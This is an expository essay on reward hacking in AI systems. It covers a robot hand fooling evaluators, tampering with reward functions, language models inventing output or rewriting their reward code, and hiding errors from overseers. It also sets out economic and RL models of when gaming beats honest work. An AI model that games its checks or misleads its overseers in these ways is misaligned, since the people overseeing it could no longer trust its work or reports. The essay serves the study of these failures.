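# When manipulating the oversight channel is cheaper than doing the assigned task

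## Two ways to get work approved

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an AI system, or agent, by making rewarded behaviour more likely. For most useful work, a person or program has to judge whether the agent has earned the reward, for example by reading its answer or running tests on its code. The agent can get the reward by doing the work or by influencing the judgement, and the second sometimes takes less skill. Researchers have seen both simulated robots and language models influence the judgement.

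One of the plainest cases is a simulated robot hand whose task was to grasp an object while human evaluators judged video of its attempts. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes how the hand moved between the camera and the object, where it "only appeared to be grasping it". The evaluators had trouble judging depth, so they mistook this for a grasp and approved it.

The training method explains why this paid. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, replaced the usual hand-written score with human choices. A contractor watched two clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one, on average within three to five seconds. A separate program, the reward predictor, learned to forecast those picks. It gave each clip a score *r*, the sum of the rewards it predicted over the length of the clip,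 and training adjusted it until the scores fitted the human choices under this rule:

P(human prefers clip A to clip B) = exp(*r*(A)) / [exp(*r*(A)) + exp(*r*(B))]

A clip that scores two points higher than the other should win about 88% of the time. RL pushed the agent towards behaviour with a high predicted score. The humans gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

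No one in that loop checks whether the hand is holding anything. The predictor fits the evaluators' choices, which depend on the picture. Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming a 10% chance that an evaluator answers at random. But an optical illusion will mislead most people who look through the same camera, and in the same way, so the predictor fits their mistake as if it were a preference.

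The example has four parts that are easy to confuse. The task was to grasp the object. The overseer, the person or system whose judgement of the work decides the reward, was the evaluator. The reward was the number the predictor gave the agent. The oversight channel lay between the work and the reward, and includes what the overseer sees, believes and prefers, as well as the machinery that records the judgement. For the robot hand, the channel was made up of a camera angle, a very short clip, an evaluator's idea of what grasping looks like, a database of choices, and the predictor.

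An agent takes the honest route when it gains approval by completing the task as people intended, and the influence route when it gains approval by acting on the oversight channel instead. The hand took the influence route by only appearing to grasp the object. OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to estimate. This made the illusion harder to create without changing how hard it was to grasp the object.

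Training of this kind is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward comes from human judgements or from a model that predicts them. Developers have since used RLHF widely on language models, including ChatGPT.

### Gaming a measure and tampering with it

The hand's behaviour is an example of specification gaming, or reward hacking, which means meeting the stated measure of success without achieving what its designers wanted it to measure. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes an example with no human evaluator. A robot arm had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. Instead of performing the fairly difficult manoeuvre of lifting one block onto the other, the agent flipped the red block over, which put its bottom face on top and earned the reward. The reward came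 from a grader, which is an automated overseer such as a test suite, a scoring program or a model that marks answers.

Language models do the same in office work. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) counts an action as gaming if it scores highly but the developers or users did not intend it. In one of the paper's eight tests, a model works through a set of task files and saves its answers. One file, which should contain an article to summarise, is empty. According to the prompt, a program will check only whether every task has an answer in the right basic format. Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older Anthropic model, read the checking program and then made up a summary of the missing article. It could not have written a summary honestly, but it could have chosen honest failure, which means telling the overseer that it had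 not completed the task.

All the frontier models in that study gamed at least some of the time in most of the eight settings. The study also compared four pairs of open models, before and after RL training for reasoning. The hack rate, the share of runs in which an agent uses a cheat available to it, rose in every pair, by between 32% and 170% in relative terms. Those models date from 2025 or earlier, but according to *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), developers' own release documents for recent frontier models still report reward hacking, and some hacks have caused real-world incidents.

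Reward tampering is more invasive. The agent changes the process that produces the reward, whereas ordinary gaming exploits a flaw in a measure that stays fixed. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, describe three kinds:

- **Tampering with the reward function**, the code that turns information about the world into a number. Some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making particular moves inside the game. A capable agent could use it to set its own score.
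- **Tampering with the feedback** that trains or updates the reward function. An agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer might design its own update, one that always awards the maximum.
- **Tampering with the inputs** to the reward function. A self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, and stops driving.

The Super Mario bug is real, but the agents in all three examples are imaginary. To make the idea exact, Everitt and colleagues use a toy world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. Its reward at each step is

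reward = *a* × (diamonds in the goal area) + *b* × (rocks in the goal area)

The designers want diamonds, so the intended values are *a* = 1 and *b* = −1. The world starts with values that wrongly reward rocks, and visiting the user's square corrects them. Two other squares switch *a* and *b* between −1 and 1 whenever the agent stands on them. An agent that maximises the reward it observes will set both to 1 and then collect both rocks and diamonds. In another version, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its own camera lens. The plan with the highest reward is to cover the whole view with them and walk to the goal area.

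*AI Safety Gridworlds* is a public collection of toy worlds like this one, and *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) converts them to text so that language models can play them. Without any training on the tasks, the models earned high visible reward but did poorly on a hidden measure of safety. RL on the visible reward widened the gap between the two.

The definitions of gaming and tampering don't separate the two cleanly. Everitt and colleagues treat input tampering as a kind of gaming, because the reward function stays intact but receives false information. The 2019 version of their paper lists the robot hand as a real case of input tampering. The distinction also depends on the designers' intent, because an agent tampers with its input only when it alters the relation between the world and its observations beyond the range they intended. A robot that turns its head changes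 its view, but that isn't tampering.

### Where influence can act

Whether cheating takes less effort than doing the task depends partly on where along the oversight channel an agent acts. It can act at four points, which differ greatly in the effort and access they require.

An agent can most easily manipulate how its output looks, since producing output is already its job. The robot hand and the invented summary are both examples of this.

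An agent can also influence what the overseer believes about events they can't see. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that installs software while a human judges its work from a log file. The assistant can redirect error messages away from the log, and a human who sees no errors may conclude that nothing went wrong. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built a test with a similar incentive to hide information, in which an email assistant decides which messages its user should read and one message recommends replacing the assistant with a better one.

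The overseer's preferences are a stranger target for manipulation. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a system that gives traffic directions and earns reward when its users are satisfied. It could give good directions, or it could nudge people towards destinations that are easier to reach, which would satisfy them just as much. Yudkowsky, in *User manipulation*, argues more generally that an agent built to follow instructions will, by default, predict more success in futures where the instructions are easier, so it has a reason to bring those futures about.

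Finally, an agent can interfere with how the verdict is recorded. In another test by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, a customer-service agent is supposed to send every customer a link for rating the conversation, but it can raise its average rating by not sending the link to angry customers. A more drastic method is to rewrite the score itself. Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language models on a series of tasks that were progressively easier to game, and some of the models then rewrote their own reward function without being trained to. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) calls the finding striking but notes that the rate was below 1% in unfamiliar environments and that such an artificial sequence of tasks may not arise naturally.

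### Manipulating a person, cheating a program

Some of these acts work on a person's beliefs, while others exploit software. When an agent special-cases the tests or edits the score file, the remedy is to improve the software it cheated. Attempts to influence a human overseer are harder to judge, because changing someone's mind is often legitimate. For example, an agent may try to win approval by explaining why its unusual solution is correct.

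Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts and sound reasons, and succeeds only if they survive the listener's scrutiny. Manipulation deliberately bypasses the listener's reasoning by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. Deception, the deliberate causing of false beliefs, is one form of manipulation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* draws much the same distinction but warns that researchers disagree about how to apply it.

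By this standard, an agent that deliberately hides an error message from a person is deceiving them. Steering travellers towards easy destinations can be manipulation even if the agent says nothing false. The rating link is an awkward case because it gives a false picture to the managers who read the average, while the customers are not misled and the rating software works as designed.

RLHF blurs the boundary further, because its reward model is a program that stands in for a person. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between whether the work is correct, whether a human rates it as correct, and what reward the training system gives. An agent can raise the reward without improving the other two. The paper cites a summarising model that scored well on an automatic measure even though its summaries were barely readable and any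 human reader would have rejected them on sight. It is worse when the human's rating also rises but correctness does not, because the false positive rate, the share of wrong work that an overseer accepts as right, can then go up without anyone noticing.

### No plan is needed

Because these definitions include the word "deliberately", it is unclear whether the robot hand deceived anyone. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, say that a system has intent when we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. There is little reason to think the hand did this. Some of the movements it tried happened to produce a convincing picture, the evaluators preferred those, and training made them more common.

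Lang and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Let *G* be the true value of what an agent did, and *G*obs the value that a human would expect after seeing only the observations. The human's overestimate is *G*obs − *G* whenever that is positive, and zero otherwise. If observations follow from events without randomness, RLHF with unlimited comparisons favours the policy (the agent's rule for choosing actions) with the highest average *G*obs. In other words, it favours whatever looks best. Now suppose that the best-looking policy is not truly the best, and that the truly best policy does not look best. Then the best-looking policy must do at least one of two things:

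- It raises both the average overestimate and its apparent value, compared with the truly best policy. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation.
- It gives up real value in order to correct an underestimate, for instance by filling the log with detail that the human would rather not read. They call this overjustification.

The proof doesn't refer to the agent's intentions. In the software example, whether training teaches the assistant to hide errors depends on how suspicious the human is. It does if the human thinks a silent log is unlikely to conceal a failure, but not above a certain level of suspicion. In a small simulation, this change happened at exactly the predicted level. The model idealises the human evaluator by assuming their choices follow a simple formula, but Lang and colleagues expect real evaluators to cause problems at least as bad. The gap between appearance and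 value would disappear if the evaluator were an ideal reasoner who knew exactly which policy had produced the log, a case Lang and colleagues consider unrealistic.

Wen and colleagues looked for the same effect in language models. They used ordinary RLHF, with nothing in the rewards, data or prompts designed to encourage deception. The models still became better at convincing people, but not at doing the tasks.

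Intent still matters for predicting what an agent will do. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the checking program before it invented the summary, and an agent that can do that may find cheats that no earlier reward had reinforced. But the influence route includes both agents that work out a cheat and agents that stumbled on one in training.

An agent that can influence its overseer won't necessarily do so. Carroll and colleagues expect that a system that can easily influence people will often have an incentive to do it, and that the incentive will probably disappear where influence is difficult enough. The choice also depends on how hard the assigned task is, and the difficulty of either option can change. Krakovna and colleagues observe that a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss, though presumably the better algorithm is also better at the task.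 A harder task takes more effort to do honestly, and it may also make the overseer easier to influence, if the overseer struggles to tell good work from bad. What determines whether an agent does the task or influences the overseer, and does the answer change as tasks get harder?

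## The cost comparison and when gaming wins

An agent with a task in front of it can do the work, influence the overseer, or admit that it has failed. A simple model gives each option an average payoff:

- Honest work pays *p*ₜ·*V* − *c*ₜ, where *V* is the value of approval, *p*ₜ is the chance that the work earns it and *c*ₜ is the cost of the effort.
- Influence pays *p*ₘ·*V* − *c*ₘ − *d*·*L*. It has its own chance of approval and its own cost, plus a chance *d* that someone detects it and imposes a penalty *L*.
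- Honest failure pays a fixed amount *X*.

Influence is the agent's best option when its payoff is higher than that of either honest work or admitting failure. Suppose approval is worth 100 points, and influence succeeds 60% of the time, takes 5 points of effort, and carries a 20% risk of a 50-point penalty. Influence is then worth 60 − 5 − 10 = 45 points. On an easy task, where honest work succeeds 90% of the time and takes 10 points of effort, honest work is worth 80 points, so the agent does it. On a hard task, where honest work succeeds 20% of the time and takes 40 points of effort, it is worth −20 points, so the agent chooses influence unless admitting failure is worth more than 45. Influence is worth the same in both cases, and the agent's choice changes only because the task is harder.

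Gaming can be the better option even when the task is far from impossible. If honest work costs 40, it has to succeed at least 85% of the time to match gaming.

Honest failure matters most on the hardest tasks, and an overseer who rewards only approved work sets *X* at zero. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was in this position when it invented a summary of the missing article, because honest work had no chance of success and cheating took almost no effort. Better detection doesn't always solve the problem. In the example, influence is worth 60 − 5 − 50 = 5 even when detection is certain, which is still more than zero. This assumes the agent keeps its approval after someone catches it. If detection also cancels the approval, cheating on the hard task is no longer worthwhile once the overseer catches half of all attempts.

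A harder task may also be harder to judge. If the cheat's chance of approval rises from 60% to 80% as the task gets harder, influence is worth 65, and the overseer would have to reward an admission of failure with more than that.

The "cost" of effort for a language model might be computing time, or steps it could have spent on something else. Difficulty matters even when training rewards don't depend on effort, because an approach that needs rare skill succeeds less often. The agent doesn't have to calculate the comparison, just as the robot hand didn't. An aversion to cheating can be included as an addition to *c*ₘ. This flexibility is also a weakness, because the inequality can fit almost any behaviour after the fact. It predicts something only when someone has measured or varied its terms.

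### Cheats that work on many tasks

Some cheats work on only one task, such as inventing the contents of a missing file, while others work on any task with the same overseer. For example, an agent that finds a flaw in a checking program can reuse it on every task the program checks, even if the tasks are otherwise unrelated.

A reusable cheat has a fixed cost *F*, for finding or building it, and a smaller cost *k* each time the agent uses it. Over *n* tasks, the average cost is

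*c*ₘ = *F*/*n* + *k*

Suppose *F* is 200, *k* is 1, and the other numbers stay the same. The cheat is worth −151 if used on one task, 29 per task over 10 tasks, and 47 per task over 100. With five or more tasks, it beats an honest failure worth zero. It never beats an easy task worth 80, because its value per task stays below 49.

Once the agent has built the cheat, the fixed cost no longer affects its choices. Each further use is worth 49, so the agent will also cheat on tasks that were worth 40 to do honestly. If a few impossible tasks make the cheat worth building, they can therefore lead the agent to cheat on tasks it was able to do. Several agents can also share the fixed cost, as happened in July 2026 on a set of tasks called ExploitGym.

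An agent that learns an honest skill also spreads the effort over many tasks. Learning to program takes a lot of effort, but it helps with every programming task afterwards. The comparison depends on whether gaming or honest skill carries over to more of the tasks the agent will face.

### When a scoring rule can make honest effort pay

Computer scientists have studied the same choice in people under the name strategic classification. They model how people respond to a rule used to make decisions about them, such as a credit score or a hiring filter, when those people know the rule and can change its inputs. The models assume that people choose the response that benefits them most, and apply to AI agents only as far as training makes agents behave that way.

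Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, distinguish gaming from improvement by their effects. Gaming raises the score without changing the underlying quality, while improvement raises both. Their example is a software company that favours job applicants who contribute to open-source projects. This rule encourages improvement if contributing makes people better programmers, but gaming if good programmers merely happen to contribute more.

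Miller and colleagues show that rewarding a symptom of good work, rather than its causes, can improve the work, depending on costs. In their model, a cause *X* raises the quality *Y*, which in turn affects a symptom *Z*. The rule scores *Z* alone. Say the agent can raise *X* by *a* and *Z* by *b*, at a cost of ½(*a*² − 2*ab* + 2*b*²). The negative middle term means that raising *X* reduces the cost of raising *Z*. The agent's best response is to raise both by one unit, which improves the true quality by one. If the middle term is positive, the best response is to raise *Z* by one and *lower* *X* by one, which reduces the quality. Passing tests is a symptom of good code, so rewarding it works as long as writing good code is the easiest way to pass.

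In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2019) work out exactly when a scoring rule can induce the effort an evaluator wants. In their example, a teacher sees a test mark and a homework mark, and a student has a fixed budget of effort. Each unit of effort spent studying adds 2 to both marks. A unit spent cheating on the test or copying homework adds 3, but only to the corresponding mark.

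Dishonesty raises either mark by itself more per unit of effort than studying does. But the student who gives up one unit of studying needs two-thirds of a unit of cheating and two-thirds of a unit of copying to make up for it, which is more effort in total. If marks rise in proportion to effort and the teacher weights them equally, studying earns 2 points of final grade per unit, while cheating or copying earns 1.5. Studying stays ahead as long as neither mark carries more than two-thirds of the weight.

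The general test is to find the smallest amount of other effort that would produce features at least as good as one unit of the wanted effort does. If that amount is less than one unit, no rule can induce any of the wanted effort, provided that better features never lower the score. Otherwise, a weighted sum of the features can induce it. Kleinberg and Raghavan extend this to mixtures of several kinds of effort. The total effort available and the rate at which returns diminish affect which weights work, but not whether any do. If cheating and copying each added 5 instead of 3, the student could replace a unit of studying with four-fifths of a unit of cheating and copying combined, and no grading scheme would get the student to study.

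This result depends on the two cheats being separate. Suppose the student had one trick that added 3 to both marks. Two-thirds of a unit of it would replace a unit of studying, and again no weighting of the marks would make studying the better choice. An agent that can edit its score file has a trick like this. A second check makes honest work more attractive only if cheating on it takes extra effort. The evaluator also has to know how each kind of effort affects the features, and an overseer can't know this about a cheat they haven't thought of.

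#### When improvements last

The teacher's solution isn't available when there is only one feature and one decision. Gaming and improving both raise the same score towards the same threshold, so the agent chooses whichever costs less. If gaming costs less per unit, no threshold will lead the agent to improve without outside help such as a subsidy.

In *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026), the agent instead faces such decisions repeatedly. Each pass promotes it to a level with a higher reward and a higher threshold, and a failure can send it back down. A fraction γ of any real improvement carries over to the next round, but none of the effect of gaming does. The agent values a reward in the next round at a fraction β of the same reward now.

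Let improvement cost *c*⁺ per unit and gaming *c*⁻. A unit of improvement bought today leaves γ units tomorrow, and the agent no longer has to buy those. That saving is worth βγ*c*⁺ today, so the real price of improvement is

*c*⁺ − βγ*c*⁺ = (1 − βγ)*c*⁺

If gaming costs less than this limit, the agent never improves, whatever the thresholds are. When β and γ are both 0.8, the limit falls to 36% of the cost of improvement. Huang and colleagues simulated agents whose starting qualifications followed the distribution of US credit scores, and searched for the designer's best set of levels under four combinations of costs. The designer's utility is the value of accurate decisions and well-qualified agents, minus the cost of the rewards.

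| Cost of improving | Cost of gaming | Gaming cost below which no one improves | Best number of levels | Designer's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.29 | 6 | 630.4 |
| 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.54 | 7 | 629.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.29 | 2 | 628.8 |
| 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.54 | 8 | 107.9 |

In the third row, gaming costs half as much as improving, yet the designer still gets honest effort and almost the full utility. The scheme fails only in the last row, where the cost of gaming falls below the threshold.

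Meeting this condition is necessary for honesty but doesn't guarantee it, because the thresholds also have to be right. If a threshold is too high, the agent will game if it can reach it and give up if it can't. Designers who misjudge the agent can set thresholds badly without knowing it. In the simulations, overestimating by 10% how much of an improvement survives led every agent to game in the long run and cut the designer's utility by 82%. Overestimating the cost of gaming by 30% cut utility by only 12% and led to no gaming. Underestimating the agent's ability and patience is safer than overestimating them.

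The model assumes that improvements last and cheats don't. This may not hold for AI agents, because a flaw in a grader can last until someone fixes it. If cheats survived from round to round as well as skills do, the effort required for each would shrink by the same factor, and the agent would again choose whichever took less effort, as in the single decision.

#### Near misses and distant targets

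*Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) studies a choice between manipulating, improving, and doing nothing, which is close to the choice at the start of this section. Manipulation carries no penalty, and each action's payoff is the increase in the chance of acceptance minus the action's cost. Manipulation and improvement both raise a person's score by an uncertain amount. Improvement costs more but tends to raise the score further.

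Suppose manipulation costs 0.2 and adds anywhere from 0 to 10 points, all equally likely, while improvement costs 0.4 and adds anywhere from 0 to 20. Someone less than 4 points short of the threshold does best to manipulate. Someone between 4 and 12 points short does best to improve, and anyone further away should do nothing. If the cost of improvement rises to 0.7, nobody improves. Those less than 8 points short manipulate, and the rest do nothing.

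These are two of the three patterns that Alhanouti and Naghizadeh find. The third arises when improvement costs are moderate. People far from the threshold manipulate because improvement costs too much for such an uncertain result, people closer in improve, and those just short of the threshold manipulate. The relative costs and effectiveness of the two actions decide which pattern occurs, while moving the threshold only shifts the points at which people switch. Under some further assumptions, a firm that expects gaming does best to set a higher threshold. This reduces manipulation by unqualified people and, where the cost of improvement is low enough, makes everyone more likely to improve, but it also forces more qualified people to manipulate to get in.

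The two models differ on which agents game. In the model by Huang and colleagues, when the threshold is moderately high, agents near it improve and agents further away game. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh find the reverse when improvement takes little effort. The results differ because Huang and colleagues let an agent close any gap with enough gaming, whereas gaming in the other model takes a fixed amount of effort and has a limited range, so it mostly helps agents just below the threshold.

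A harder task doesn't always make cheating more attractive. A coding agent that can only special-case a test or two will cheat when its program almost works. If it can rewrite the whole test suite, cheating works equally well no matter how bad the program is, as in the example with payoffs of 80 and −20.

### When the overseer measures only part of the work

Much gaming is a matter of degree. The agent does the work but focuses its effort on the parts the overseer is checking. In economists' standard model of this, an employer (the principal) hires an agent whose effort it can't observe directly.

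*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a dispute about paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity and creative thinking. Some teachers raised scores with even less effort by cheating. In 1989, for example, a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave students the answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

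In the model, rewarding one activity draws attention away from the others. Suppose a homeowner hiring a builder values punctuality, which is easy to measure, and care and courtesy, which are not. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if a careless job is worth nothing to the homeowner, the best contract that combines a base wage with a bonus proportional to the measured result has a bonus of zero. Any bonus for punctuality would lead the builder to put all effort into finishing on time. On a fixed wage, the builder is still willing to do a certain amount of work and will divide it as the homeowner asks. The proof depends on that willingness, because an agent that worked only when rewarded for it would not build the house on a fixed wage.

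If an agent can manipulate the performance measure and wastes resources by doing so, the principal has to balance that waste against the extra work that stronger incentives produce. A change in how much effort manipulation takes then matters even if nothing else changes. *Performance Manipulation* (2026) applies this reasoning to people in machine learning contests. AI tools have made mechanical ways of raising a score easy, so contestants put too much effort into them and too little into the creative work that the organisers value.

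Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, carry the model over to AI. The work has several qualities, and the principal gives each one a weight *w*. The evaluation gives a reward weight *r* to some of the qualities and ignores the rest. A number λ between 0 and 1 describes how far the evaluation, as opposed to the principal's real aims, drives the agent's behaviour. One could estimate λ by comparing what the agent does with and without evaluation. The agent then behaves as if it multiplied each true weight by a "distortion index":

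*D* = λ(*r*/*w*) + (1 − λ) for a quality that the evaluation measures

*D* = 1 − λ for a quality that it ignores

Suppose the principal equally values whether code runs and whether it is readable, but the evaluation measures only whether it runs. Let λ = 0.5 and *r*/*w* = 2, and let each quality equal the square root of the effort spent on it. The index is then 1.5 for running code and 0.5 for readable code. With square roots, the agent does best by dividing effort in proportion to the squares of these numbers, so it spends 90% of its effort on making the code run and 10% on making it readable, while the ideal split for the principal is 50:50.

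With 100 units of effort, the measured quality rises from 7.1 to 9.5, a gain of 34%. The true value, which is the sum of the two qualities, falls from 14.1 to 12.6, a loss of 11%. Anyone watching only the measure would see an improvement. The loss is fairly small because, in a sum, the gain in one quality partly offsets the loss in the other. If the true value were their product instead, as it might be when code has to run and someone has to maintain it, the same split of effort would lose 40% of the value.

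#### What the proof covers

Wang and Huang's central result holds up. When an evaluation has some influence on the agent but rewards only some qualities, the agent puts no more effort into the unrewarded ones than the principal would want. It puts in less whenever both the ideal split of effort and the agent's own split give every quality some effort. The proof assumes that the agent has a fixed budget of effort and that the qualities don't depend on each other. Where effort on one quality also improves another, the shortfall shrinks, as Wang and Huang acknowledge. The result shows the direction of the error but not its size, so it doesn't imply that every evaluated agent will cheat badly.

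The index is less dependable as a forecast. According to the paper, when all the qualities respond to effort in the same way, the agent will put too much effort into any measured quality whose index is above 1. This prediction fails for three equally valued qualities with indices of 1.1, 5.5 and 0.5, because the split of effort depends on how each index compares with the others. Under the same square-root rule, the quality with the index of 1.1 gets about 4% of the effort, though its ideal share is a third, and the quality with the index of 5.5 gets nearly all the rest.

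Wang and Huang also argue that the problem gets worse as agents gain tools, because each pair of tools that can interact adds another quality to check. If every pair interacts, 10 tools create at least 55 qualities and 100 tools create at least 5,050. An evaluator who adds five checks per tool would cover at most 91% of the qualities with 10 tools and at most 10% with 100. Coverage falls towards zero as the number of tools grows, assuming that checking budgets grow more slowly than the square of that number.

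Wang and Huang conclude that distortion must grow as coverage falls, but their earlier result doesn't establish this. An evaluation that measures nothing doesn't distort anything, because all the indices are then equal. With many equally valued qualities, λ at 0.5 and *r*/*w* at 2, the loss of value peaks at 13% when the evaluation covers a quarter of the qualities, and is only 2% at 1% coverage. The conclusion follows if the total reward stays the same as coverage falls and concentrates on whatever the evaluation still measures, in which case the loss at 1% coverage is 80%. Wang and Huang don't make that assumption, though it seems reasonable for an agent that depends on a single final score.

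#### Is one overall score a problem in itself?

Wang and Huang argue that this counting still matters when an overseer judges the whole result at once and gives it one score, because a single score gives the agent only one dimension of feedback and so controls a vanishing share of a long list of qualities. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, makes the related argument that reward hacking naturally results from compressing many-sided human aims into something as simple as one number.

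The reply is mistaken because the number of scores an evaluation produces can differ from the number of qualities that affect them. In Wang and Huang's model, the principal's objective is a single number, the weighted sum of the qualities. A score proportional to that sum would give every quality the same index, and the agent would split its effort 50:50.

*Performance Measurement in Multi-Task Agencies* (Thiele, 2007) studies an agent who performs many tasks and gets a bonus if a single yes-or-no signal is favourable. The agent divides effort in proportion to how strongly each task affects the signal. If those proportions match the tasks' true values, the agent divides effort ideally, even though the signal carries only one bit. Otherwise, the distortion is measured by the angle between the vector of the tasks' effects on the signal and the vector of their true values. Thiele takes this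 measure from *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002). A signal that ignores one of two equally valuable tasks is 45 degrees off, and in Thiele's model the principal earns half as much from it as from a perfectly aligned signal.

Combining everything into one score is therefore harmless if the score gives each quality the right weight. Getting the weights right is hard, and a single score makes it harder to find out which quality went wrong. A good score must also give no credit for activities that only look valuable. Thiele includes a case of such an activity, which contributes nothing to the firm but makes the favourable signal more likely. The influence route is another. Even a score that weights every real quality perfectly will reward manipulation if the agent can raise it by misleading the overseer.

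### Spending effort on making evaluation worse

In the results so far, the agent takes the evaluation as given. Wang and Huang conjecture that this changes above a certain level of capability. A weak agent puts all its effort into producing work, though it favours the qualities that the evaluation rewards. A stronger one diverts part of its effort into making its work harder to evaluate, for example by producing output too complicated for the evaluator to assess accurately. Wang and Huang call these the Goodhart regime and the Campbell regime, after two scholars who described similar effects in social science.

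Effort spent on the assigned task has diminishing returns. An agent with little capacity gains a lot from each unit of effort it spends on the task. As its capacity grows, the easy gains run out, and eventually it gains more by spending the next unit on degrading the evaluation. The agent switches because its capacity has grown, even though its aims are the same. Wang and Huang present this as an economic account of Nick Bostrom's "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and defects once it is strong enough.

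They acknowledge that they haven't proved it. They assume that evaluation never gets better as the agent becomes more capable, and they leave part of the mathematics unchecked. A more serious difficulty is that damaging the evaluation hurts the agent in their model, because the agent loses the reward for any quality that is no longer evaluated. In the example with code that runs and is readable, the agent's payoff is 15.8 while the evaluation works and 7.1 if it measures nothing, so the agent would give up some payoff to protect the evaluator.

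The conjecture also requires that the agent still collects the reward when the overseer can't judge the work. This is plausible if the overseer tends to approve work they don't understand, in which case confusing them raises *p*ₘ in the original comparison. If the overseer rejects anything unclear, confusing them wastes effort.

Even with that assumption, whether there is a threshold depends on how the reward from manipulation grows with effort. Suppose an agent earns 10 times the square root of the effort it puts into work, and 1 per unit of effort it puts into manipulation. It puts its first 25 units into work and the rest into manipulation, so an agent with 100 units spends three-quarters of them on manipulation. This is the sudden change that Wang and Huang have in mind. But if the agent earns 2 times the square root of the effort it puts into manipulation, it spends about 4% of its effort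 on manipulation at every level of capability, so there is no threshold.

They also conjecture a "capability trap", a range in which a more capable agent leaves the principal worse off. A threshold alone isn't enough to cause this. In the example with a cutoff at 25 units, the agent does the same amount of honest work however capable it becomes, so the principal stops gaining but doesn't lose. The principal would lose only if manipulation did damage of its own or made honest work less rewarding, so that the agent did less honest work.

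## How training favours the route that pays more often

RL strengthens whatever the agent tried and earned reward for, so it mostly favours routes that the agent finds early and that earn reward often. The effort a route takes matters only if the reward includes a penalty for length or time. Without such a penalty, a model that works through 10,000 words of reasoning to solve a programming problem earns the same reward as one that changes two lines of the test file.

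Reward can't strengthen a route the agent never tries. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes this point about a model's motivations as well as its actions, since only those that come up during training get a score. In a training run of 100,000 attempts, a cheat the model tries once in 10,000 attempts will come up about ten times, while one it tries once in a million has roughly a 10% chance of coming up at all, however high its reward would have been.

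### How fast a rare cheat spreads

The simplest case has two routes, influence (M) and the task (T). The model gives each a score, *z*ₘ or *z*ₜ, and picks influence with probability

πₘ = exp(*z*ₘ) / [exp(*z*ₘ) + exp(*z*ₜ)]

Suppose a model influences the oversight channel with probability πₘ and does the task with probability πₜ = 1 − πₘ. These probabilities come from a softmax, the same formula language models use to choose each word from many more options. If influence gives an average reward of *r*ₘ and honest work gives *r*ₜ, the model's average reward is πₘ*r*ₘ + πₜ*r*ₜ.

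Policy gradient methods, the usual kind of RL for language models, adjust each score in proportion to how much a small increase in it would raise the average reward. A small increase in *z*ₘ moves probability from honest work to influence at a rate of πₘπₜ, and each unit of probability that moves changes the reward by *r*ₘ − *r*ₜ. So *z*ₘ rises at a rate of πₘπₜ(*r*ₘ − *r*ₜ), and *z*ₜ falls at the same rate. The difference between the two scores is the log-odds of influence, meaning the logarithm of πₘ/πₜ. With the learning rate set to 1, it grows at

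2 · πₘ · πₜ · (*r*ₘ − *r*ₜ)

Suppose the model tries influence 1% of the time, and influence always earns a reward of 1. If honest work succeeds 90% of the time, the log-odds of trying influence grow at 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.1, or about 0.002. If honest work succeeds only 20% of the time, the last factor is 0.8 instead of 0.1, so the log-odds grow eight times as fast, even though influence is no easier on the harder task and earns no more reward.

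Growth also speeds up as the cheat becomes more common, because πₘ is one of the factors. The cheat takes 68 units of training time to go from 1% of attempts to 50% on the hard task, and 541 on the easy task. In both cases, nearly half of that time is spent going from 1% to 2%. A developer who watches the hack rate will see it stay low for a long time and then rise steeply. The starting rate matters about as much as the reward, since a cheat that begins at 0.1% takes nine times as long to reach 50% as one that begins at 1%. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* uses a similar simplified model to illustrate how routes that are already common increase their lead over others.

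How much rarity matters depends on the learning rule. Evolutionary biologists use the replicator equation, in which a type's share of a population grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes this equation as the limit of standard learning rules when their steps become very small. Under it, the log-odds grow at *r*ₘ − *r*ₜ, regardless of rarity. Growth is still eight times faster on the hard task, but a cheat that starts at 0.1% instead of 1% takes only one and a half times as long to spread.

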